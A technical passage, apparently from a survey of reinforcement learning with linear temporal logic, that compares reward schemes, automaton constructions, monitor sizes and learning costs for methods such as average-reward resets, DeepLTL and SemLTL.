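The ζ reduction and the two-discount scheme both depend on restarts. Once a guess has failed, the LDBA for φ stays in "failed", so an agent that never restarts gets no more reward and learns nothing more about when to jump. Kazemi and colleagues replace restarts with a reset action, which returns the automaton to its initial state, leaves the agent where it is and gives a negative reward c. Each accepting transition gives a reward of 1, and the learner maximizes the average reward per step.

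The penalty removes the incentive to step in and out of the goal and reset after every visit. With c = −1, an agent that takes one accepting transition per reset gets an average reward of 0, while an agent that stays at the goal gets 1 per step. The proof requires a penalty larger than 1/p, where p is a lower bound on how often a memoryless policy resets if it resets infinitely often. The proof does not cover policies with unlimited memory. An agent that stays at the goal for one step, resets, stays for two, resets, and so on also approaches an average reward of 1 per step, but it violates FG goal.

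A plain reward per accepting transition is safe here because of two assumptions. The agent can get from any environment state to any other, and the requirement is an absolute liveness requirement, meaning that a satisfying trace still satisfies it after any finite trace is added at the front. The best satisfaction probability is then either 0 or 1, because an agent that fails can go back and try again, and no policy has to give up certain satisfaction to take accepting transitions more often.

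FG goal is an absolute liveness requirement, but φ is not, because adding {trap} to the front of a trace that satisfies φ produces a trace that violates it. Kazemi and colleagues note that placing F in front of any satisfiable formula gives an absolute liveness requirement. Fφ is equivalent to FG(goal ∧ ¬trap), which allows any finite number of entries into the trap. The average-reward method can therefore handle FG goal while a separate monitor penalizes entering the trap, but the theorem does not cover that combination.

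Kazemi and colleagues compared their average-reward method with the ζ reduction and the two-discount scheme in unbroken runs of 10 million steps, with 200 random parameter settings for each method and task. On many tasks, no setting of the two older methods produced a successful policy. On every task, at least one setting of the average-reward method reached probability 1.

The average-reward method lost most of its advantage when the older methods were allowed restarts. With parameters tuned by hand, it was the fastest on three of ten tasks. On a frozen lake with 16 cells, it took 1.0 seconds, compared with 20.2 for the ζ reduction and 9.9 for the two-discount scheme. On a task with 1,296 states, it took 16.4 seconds, while the other two took 3.5 and 3.1. The method is therefore most useful for systems that cannot restart, such as an industrial process.

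### Gradients through the automaton

Some physics simulators calculate how a small change in an action would change the next state. A learner can use these derivatives to improve its policy directly, but they don't help with acceptance rewards, because a small change in state usually leaves the reward unchanged. For example, a robot outside the goal keeps the same label and the same reward of zero if it moves a centimetre closer without entering it.

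*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) replaces each true-or-false proposition with a probability that varies smoothly with the environment state. The automaton state becomes a list of weights, one per state, and jumps likewise become soft choices. Suppose all the weight is on "committed", and goal has a probability of 0.8 and trap a probability of 0. After the step, "committed" has weight 0.8 and "failed" has weight 0.2. Moving towards the goal raises the weight on "committed", so the reward now has a useful derivative.

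They prove a bound, which the designer can tighten, on the difference between the soft and the ordinary reward. On simulated robots, they report up to twice the return of methods with ordinary labels. The return approaches the satisfaction probability only in the limit of the two-discount scheme, so twice the return does not necessarily mean that twice as many runs satisfy the formula.

Soft labels should not be used to count violations. If the soft label gives trap a probability of 0.01 at each of 100 steps, "broken" accumulates a weight of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, even if the agent never touches the trap. The violation monitor should keep using the ordinary labels.

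### Policies that follow a path through the automaton

The methods so far train a new policy for every formula. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, train a single policy that can attempt formulas it has never seen, including ones such as FG goal. The policy receives a description of what the automaton needs next:

1. A search finds every path from the current automaton state to a cycle with an accepting state.
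2. The program turns each path into a sequence of pairs. The first part of a pair lists the labels that advance the automaton along the path, and the second lists the labels that would take it somewhere else.
3. A neural network estimates the return that the agent can expect from each sequence.
4. The agent follows the sequence with the highest estimate until the automaton state changes.

After the jump, the pair for φ at every step is to obtain {goal} and to avoid ∅ and every label that contains trap. Training uses sequences of such pairs directly, so the program needs no formulas until the test.

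The estimates let the agent compare ways of satisfying a formula. If it has to reach a green or a yellow zone without touching a blue one, and a blue zone lies in front of the green one, it can choose yellow. Jackermeier and Abate report that their policy satisfies formulas more often and in fewer steps than earlier multi-task methods.

Jackermeier and Abate's training objective deliberately gives some weight to speed. It gives a reward of 1 for every visit to an accepting state and discounts every step, like the plain reward from the beginning of this section. For the task F charger at γ = 0.99, if we compare only the discounted chance of arriving, a policy that arrives after 10 steps with probability 0.9 scores 0.81, and one that always arrives after 100 steps scores 0.37. Jackermeier and Abate accept this preference for speed because slow policies are often useless in practice, but the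 learned policy may not maximize the satisfaction probability as a result.

A designer who needs that maximum can instead use eventual discounting, a method by Cameron Voloshin and others that discounts only at visits to accepting states. Apart from a constant factor, this is the two-discount scheme with no discounting outside accepting states. The learned policy's satisfaction probability falls short of the best possible by at most 2 ln(1/γ) · O, where γ is the discount factor at accepting states and O is the largest expected number of accepting visits that any policy makes on failing traces. If O is 10, the bound is 0.20 for γ = 0.99 and 0.02 for γ = 0.999.

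Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate later replaced these lists with Boolean formulas, which are a more compact input because n propositions allow up to 2ⁿ labels.

### Deadlines

As in the overtaking rule, a deadline turns a liveness requirement into one that a monitor can check. In 2019, Bozkurt and colleagues mentioned time-bounded formulas as an alternative that a program can translate directly into rewards. For FG goal, the closest substitute is "be at the goal at every step from step N on", written as G goal with N copies of X in front. A run that reaches a label without goal at or after step N is a bad prefix, so the methods for turning alarms into costs apply.

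The new requirement is again stricter than the original for every N, because FG goal allows the agent to settle at any time.

In the icy corridor, each attempt to settle takes two steps and succeeds with probability ½, so an agent with unlimited time succeeds with probability 1. A deadline at step 10 leaves time for five attempts, so the best probability falls to 1 − (½)⁵, or 96.9%. Moving the deadline to step 20 raises it to 99.9%.

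Other deadlines that look similar enforce different requirements:

| What the monitor checks | Satisfies FG goal but fails the check | Passes the check but violates FG goal |
|---|---|---|
| At the goal at every step from step N on | an agent that settles at step N + 1 | none |
| At the goal at least once by step N | an agent that first arrives later | an agent that arrives and then leaves for good |
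| Never away from the goal for more than N steps in a row | an agent that makes one long detour before settling | an agent that steps in and out forever |
| At the goal in the last k steps of the episode | an agent that would settle after the episode ends | an agent that would leave after the episode ends |

The third check is a common choice because its timer restarts at every visit, but it enforces a bounded version of GF goal instead of FG goal.

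Deadlines can also make an agent less safe. Suppose three steps remain, the safe route to the goal takes five, and a shortcut takes three but leads into the trap with probability 0.3. The safe route would miss the deadline, so a learner that maximizes the probability of satisfying both requirements takes the shortcut, which succeeds with probability 0.7. With no deadline, it would take the safe route. Lateness and trap entries therefore need separate penalties, with a much larger weight or a stricter limit for trap entries.

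Once the agent misses a deadline, the monitor is in a dead state and provides no further incentive to reach the goal. Acceptance rewards for the original formula can restore that incentive.

### Standing costs

The designer can give the agent a small penalty at every step until it reaches the goal, instead of setting a deadline. If the penalty ends permanently at the first visit, it encourages the agent to arrive quickly but enforces only F goal, because the agent can then leave without penalty. Penalizing every step away from the goal comes closer to enforcing FG goal. Without discounting, a policy with a finite expected total penalty satisfies FG goal with probability 1, because any run that leaves the goal infinitely often accumulates an infinite penalty.

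Discounting can break this connection. Suppose one policy reaches the goal immediately half of the time and never reaches it otherwise, while another always arrives after 80 steps and stays. With a penalty of 1 for each step before the goal and γ = 0.99, the expected discounted penalty is 50 for the first policy and about 55 for the second, so the learner selects the policy that fails half of the time. With γ = 0.999, the penalties are 500 and about 77, so it selects the policy that always arrives.

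A limit on the average cost, as in PPO-LTL, also changes the requirement. If episodes last 100 steps and the limit is 30, a policy that is away from the goal for the first 30 steps of every episode satisfies the constraint. So does one that spends 70% of its episodes entirely at the goal and never reaches it in the rest. The designer should also log standing costs separately from violations, because a step spent away from the goal does not itself violate the requirement.

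Kazemi and colleagues give a version of the standing penalty that preserves the original requirement, under the same assumptions as their average-reward method. The agent collects its task reward, but at each step, with a small probability β, the program switches on a penalty that lasts until the next accepting transition. The penalty is large enough that the best task reward with it is worth less than the worst one without it. Resets carry a separate penalty. If β is small enough and the reset penalties are large enough, the best memoryless policy on the extended product maximizes the probability of satisfying the requirement, and its task reward is as close as the designer wants to the best possible at that probability. In seven test environments, the learned policies satisfied their requirements with probability 1, and their average task reward was within about 0.1 of the optimum.

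## What the monitor costs to build and run

A monitor adds three kinds of work. A program must translate the formula into an automaton once, the training loop must update that automaton at every step, and the learner must handle a larger state space, which can require more training data. The translation has by far the worst theoretical bound, but for the short formulas that designers usually write, the extra training data is likely to matter more.

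### Worst-case size

Each state of the LDBA's initial component is a formula that can remain after some finite trace, built by combining parts of the original formula with "and" and "or". If there are n such parts, there are at most 2^(2ⁿ) combinations that differ in propositional logic, because a Boolean function of n variables has 2ⁿ possible inputs and can be true or false for each. Sickert and colleagues show a bound of the same kind for the accepting component, so the whole LDBA's size is at most double exponential in the length of the formula.

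The actual size is often far below this bound. The formula φ has five such parts (FG goal, G goal, goal, G ¬trap and ¬trap), which allow 2³² (about 4.3 billion) combinations, but its initial component has only three states, or two after simplification.

Some formulas require an LDBA of double-exponential size. Sickert and colleagues prove this with traces that consist of endlessly repeated blocks. Each block lists some n-bit strings and then gives one more string, which must be on the list. A formula whose length grows only with n² can express this rule, but the smallest LDBA for it has at least 2^(2ⁿ) states. A deterministic automaton needs a different state for each set of strings the block could have listed, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) such sets, which is 256 for n = 3 and about 4.3 billion for n = 5.

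At the start of each block, an ordinary Büchi automaton can guess which string will come last, so it only has to store that string. An LDBA cannot keep guessing, because it becomes deterministic after the jump while infinitely many blocks are still to come.

For formulas that have no U inside a G, an LDBA of single-exponential size always exists, while a deterministic Rabin automaton can still need double-exponential size. Sickert and colleagues cite earlier work for this better LDBA bound and leave open whether their own translation achieves it. The bound applies to φ, but not to G(press → red U green) or the overtaking rule.

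A monitor that only detects violations has no better worst case. In the block example, any two different lists have some string that is in one but not the other, and ending the block with that string causes a violation after only one of the lists. A deterministic violation monitor therefore needs a separate state for every list. The LTL3 monitors of Bauer and colleagues, which track two automata, are also at most double exponential in size, because the product of two double-exponential numbers is still double exponential.

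This bound applies to a monitor that the program builds in full before training. Esparza and colleagues translate a formula of length n into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton with 2^O(n) states, a single exponential. The training loop can track the set of reachable states with one bit per state. In the block example with n = 10, a complete deterministic monitor would need at least 2¹⁰²⁴ states, but a program needs only 1,024 bits to record which of the 1,024 possible strings it has seen.

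Esparza and colleagues also give LDBAs and deterministic Rabin automata the same double-exponential bound, but their constructions show why LDBAs are often smaller. Both constructions consider up to 2ⁿ guesses about which subformulas will hold forever or recur. The LDBA has a separate part for each guess and enters only one, so the sizes of the parts add up, while the Rabin automaton checks all the guesses at once, so the sizes multiply. With eight guesses that each need a three-state check, the sum is 24 states and the product is up to 3⁸ = 6,561.

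Preparing the formula can also make it much larger. Pushing a negation through α U β produces three copies of β, so ten nested untils could produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 copies of the innermost formula. Sickert and colleagues point out that the growth is linear if the program stores each repeated subformula once and refers to it wherever it occurs.

### Measured sizes

In 2016, Sickert and colleagues compared their translation with four other tools, allowing each 4 GB of memory and five minutes. The table shows the number of states for three of the other tools. Rabinizer 3.1 and ltl2dstar build deterministic Rabin automata. The last column gives the size of Spot's Büchi automaton, after conversion to an LDBA if it is nondeterministic.

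| Formula | Direct LDBA | Rabinizer | ltl2dstar | LDBA through Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If a₁ to a₄ all recur, then b₁ to b₄ all recur | 6 | 5 | 129 | 95 |
| GF aᵢ ∨ FG bᵢ for i = 1, 2 | 5 | 13 | 4,385 | 62 |
| GF aᵢ ∨ FG bᵢ for i = 1, 2, 3 | 9 | 198 | ran out | 571 |
| GF(F a ∨ GX b ∨ FG(a ∨ XX b)) | 19 | 13 | 7 | 14 |
| Three nested U operators with G between them | 92 | 139 | ran out | 14,161 |
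| Total for 359 formulas | 9,518 | 10,616 | 382,350 | 29,559 |

The direct LDBA helps most clearly on the fairness constraints in the second and third rows. For each i, the agent can guess that aᵢ will recur or that bᵢ will hold from now on. Three constraints give 2³ = 8 combinations of guesses, which, with one initial state, account for the nine states. If this pattern continues, ten constraints would give 1,025 states and 1,024 possible jumps. The automaton would still be small enough to store, but an agent would struggle to learn which jump to take.

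Across all 359 formulas, the direct LDBAs have only about 10% fewer states in total than Rabinizer's automata. This difference is uncertain because each tool ran out of time or memory twice, so the totals may leave out different formulas. On the fourth formula, both Rabin automata are smaller than the direct LDBA.

The comparison also counts only states, not sets of accepting transitions. The nine-state LDBA has three such sets, and converting them to a single set could give it up to 27 states, still far fewer than the 198 in Rabinizer's automaton. For the formula in the first row, the LDBA has four accepting sets, so the same conversion could increase it from 6 states to as many as 24, while Rabinizer needs 5.

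These figures describe tools that are ten years old. Esparza and colleagues said in 2018 that their newer translation to Rabin automata was comparable in practice to earlier ones, even without major optimisations. More recent figures from Abate and colleagues cover only LDBAs, but they come from reinforcement-learning tasks. The automata for the 14 formulas they took from the literature have between 3 and 14 states. Formulas that offer many alternatives produce larger automata. One family of formulas lets the agent choose between several three-step routes, each with its own things to avoid. In one environment, the average automaton for this family grows from 39 states with two routes to 233 with three and 753 with four.

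A designer can therefore usually translate the formula and count the states instead of relying on the bound. If the translation does not finish, the simplest fix is often to split the requirement into separate rules, provided the designer can accept missing a conflict between them.

### The cost of each step

Once the automaton exists, an update takes one table lookup for each monitor. The lookup time does not depend on the number of states, but the size of the table depends on the number of propositions. With 20 propositions, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible labels. For a four-state automaton, a table with an entry for each pair of state and label would have about 4.2 million entries, or about 17 MB at four bytes each.

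Automaton files avoid this because the condition on a single transition can cover many labels. The largest automata that Abate and colleagues built for a grid with 12 letters have about six transitions per state, although 12 propositions allow 4,096 labels. The training loop can test the conditions in turn or arrange them as a decision diagram, which tests each proposition at most once. It can also compute the next state only when a state and label first occur together, and store the result.

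The number of columns in a monitor's table depends only on the propositions that occur in its formula. A monitor for G ¬trap needs two columns, one for labels with trap and one for labels without it, even if the environment has 19 other propositions. Twenty separate monitors, each for a different proposition, therefore need two columns each, while a full table for their conjunction needs 2^20, or over a million.

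Computing the label can take much longer than the lookup. A simulator may already report collisions, but a proposition such as "within two metres of another car" may require a distance calculation for every nearby car. If the label comes from a camera image, the program may have to run a neural network at each step. An estimate of the monitor's running time should include this work unless the task already needs it.

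Zhang and colleagues timed PPO-LTL against plain PPO, with three random seeds each:

| Environment | Steps | Plain PPO | PPO-LTL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZonesEnv | 200,000 | 226.3 ± 0.5 s | 235.3 ± 0.9 s | 9.0 s, or 4.0% |
| CARLA | 100,000 | 2,536.3 ± 39.0 s | 2,557.3 ± 97.8 s | 21.0 s, or 0.8% |

The difference in ZonesEnv is about 45 microseconds per step, much larger than the spread between seeds. In CARLA, the difference is well within the spread, so it could be due to chance. An overhead of 45 microseconds per step would add 4.5 seconds to a CARLA run, too little to detect in this comparison. The percentage overhead is low in CARLA mainly because the simulator is slow, taking about 25 milliseconds per step compared with about 1 millisecond in ZonesEnv.

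Both differences include more than monitoring, because PPO-LTL also estimates advantages for the costs and updates the Lagrange multipliers. A table lookup takes well under a microsecond on an ordinary processor, so most of the 45 microseconds probably comes from other work. The two methods also learn different behaviour, and more frequent crashes may add time for simulator resets.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the overhead is negligible, which is reasonable for their rules. They do not give automaton sizes, but the rules they remove one at a time in CARLA forbid collisions, leaving the track and crossing lanes. If each rule only forbids an event, a two-state automaton is enough for it. The timings are therefore weak evidence about the overhead of a monitor with dozens of rules or a slow labelling function. Because the timings compare equal numbers of training steps, they also don't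 measure whether PPO-LTL needs more steps to reach the same performance.

### What the extra states cost the learner

The product of an environment with N states and an automaton with m states has up to N · m states. For a 400-cell grid and a nine-state automaton, that is 3,600. With four actions per cell, a learner that keeps a separate estimate for every state and action has 14,400 values to learn instead of 1,600, not counting jumps. If it learned each value independently and needed 100 visits for each, it would need at least 1.44 million steps instead of 160,000.

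The real increase is often smaller because some pairs can never occur, and a learner whose episodes end at the first violation does not have to learn what to do in dead states. Counterfactual updates further reduce the number of environment steps needed by using each step for every automaton state. The parallel copy that separates failed guesses from violations slightly increases the number of states. For φ, it raises the number of automaton situations from four to five, so a 400-cell grid has up to 2,000 product states instead of 1,600.

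Separate monitors do not avoid this growth. Five monitors with three states each have only 15 states to store, but these can combine in up to 3⁵ = 243 ways, which gives up to 97,200 product states on the same grid. If one state in each monitor is dead and the episode ends at the first violation, only 2⁵ = 32 live combinations remain. Unlike a table of values, a network may also learn that a rule about doors does not affect how to avoid the trap, and then it does not need separate experience for every combination.

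The countdown test of Hahn and colleagues showed that the number of states alone does not predict how much data a learner needs. How the policy receives the automaton state can matter just as much. Abate and colleagues compared their method, SemLTL, with LTL2Action, an earlier method by Vaezipoor and others. On tasks that a finite trace can satisfy, both methods track the formula that remains to be satisfied. LTL2Action feeds the structure of this formula to a graph neural network, while SemLTL computes numerical features from it. After 20 million training steps on a grid of letters, LTL2Action satisfied 12% of the hardest tasks and SemLTL 91%. The methods used different training curricula, so the encoding may not explain the whole gap, although Abate and colleagues tried several curricula for LTL2Action on this grid and none helped.

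Splitting the automaton into subtasks is another way to make learning easier. Zhang and colleagues describe breaking a requirement into steps, each with something to reach and something to avoid, and state that this simplifies the search for a policy without changing the requirement's meaning. However, a policy that sees only the current step can lose information it needs.

Abate and colleagues show this with two rooms that the agent enters on one-way conveyor belts. Each room contains a parcel, but one also has a hammer and the other a wrench. The task is to fetch a parcel and then a tool, which is equally likely to be the hammer or the wrench. An agent that sees only "fetch a parcel" cannot know which room to choose, so it succeeds at most half of the time. SemLTL, which also receives information about the later step, quickly learned to choose the right room.

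### A new formula for every task

If a robot receives a new instruction each time it starts work, the translation has to be repeated each time. Jackermeier and Abate's DeepLTL avoids retraining, but it has to build the whole automaton and search it for paths before the first action.

Abate and colleagues derive a worst-case bound for this search. If every state has transitions to every other, the number of paths without repeated states approaches e · m! for an automaton with m states. Nine states can have about 986,000 such paths, and 20 states about 6.6 × 10¹⁸. Most automata have far fewer transitions, so the number of states does not reliably predict the search time. DeepLTL handled one group of tasks whose automata averaged 83 states, but it did not produce any action within 600 seconds on another group whose automata averaged 38.

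SemLTL builds only the states that the agent reaches. It can do this because every state in the newer translations consists of formulas. The program starts with the initial state. When it receives a label, it rewrites the formula, creates the resulting state if it does not exist yet, and computes the features for the policy.

One feature measures how close a formula is to being satisfied. The program replaces each temporal subformula with a true-or-false variable and calculates the share of assignments that make the result true. For φ, this share is ¼ because both FG goal and G ¬trap must be true. A label with trap turns the formula into false, so the share falls to 0 and the policy receives a change of −¼ for that label. The policy can therefore recognise a dangerous label in a formula it was not trained on.

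The table shows results on the letter grid, averaged over five seeds with 500 episodes each. Every row after the first covers five random formulas of one kind.

| Tasks | Average automaton states | States SemLTL built | DeepLTL success | SemLTL success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas from earlier work | 9 | 4.1 | 98% | 98% |
| Three alternative routes, each with its own things to avoid | 233 | 5.4 | no action in 600 s | 99% |
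| Six alternative routes with one thing to avoid throughout | 1,072 | 6.8 | no action in 600 s | 91% |
| Reach a goal while obeying eight reaction rules | 300 | 2.8 | no action in 600 s | 100% |

On the third group, SemLTL built fewer than 1% of the states. These figures are averages for a trained policy, which reaches its goal fairly directly. An agent that explores at random would reach more of the automaton, so building states on demand saves less when a learner trains on one formula for a long time.

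When DeepLTL can finish its search, the extra planning may still be worthwhile. On the tasks with 83 states, in which a robot moves among coloured zones, DeepLTL succeeded in 98% of episodes and SemLTL in 93%, although the spread between SemLTL's seeds was 6 percentage points. SemLTL did better on tasks that contain FG, in which the robot had to visit a series of zones and eventually stay in another. It averaged 2,503 visits to accepting states, compared with 914 for DeepLTL, in test episodes of up to 5,000 steps. The spread was again large, and the average does not show how many episodes ended with the robot settled in the right zone.

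A policy for many formulas also needs much more initial training. Abate and colleagues used 300 million steps for the robot among coloured zones, while Zhang and colleagues used 200,000 steps for a fixed set of rules in a similar environment. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first policy has to work with random layouts and a wide range of instructions. Still, they suggest that a designer with only a few fixed formulas should train a separate policy for each.

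A program that builds states on demand cannot find violations by searching for dead states until it has built the complete graph. It can still recognise the formula "false", but it may miss formulas that are less obviously unsatisfiable. Abate and colleagues give the example F r ∧ G ¬r, which no trace can satisfy, but their measure assigns it ¼, the same value as φ.

The program can fix this by testing each new formula in the initial component for satisfiability when it creates the formula's state. LTL satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, so the test can be slow for long formulas, but the program needs to run it only once for each state the agent reaches.

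In SemLTL, Abate and colleagues add a reward of −1 when the automaton enters a state that it can never leave or accept from, so that the policy also learns from failed attempts. Some of these states result from failed guesses, so counting the penalties would overstate the number of violations.
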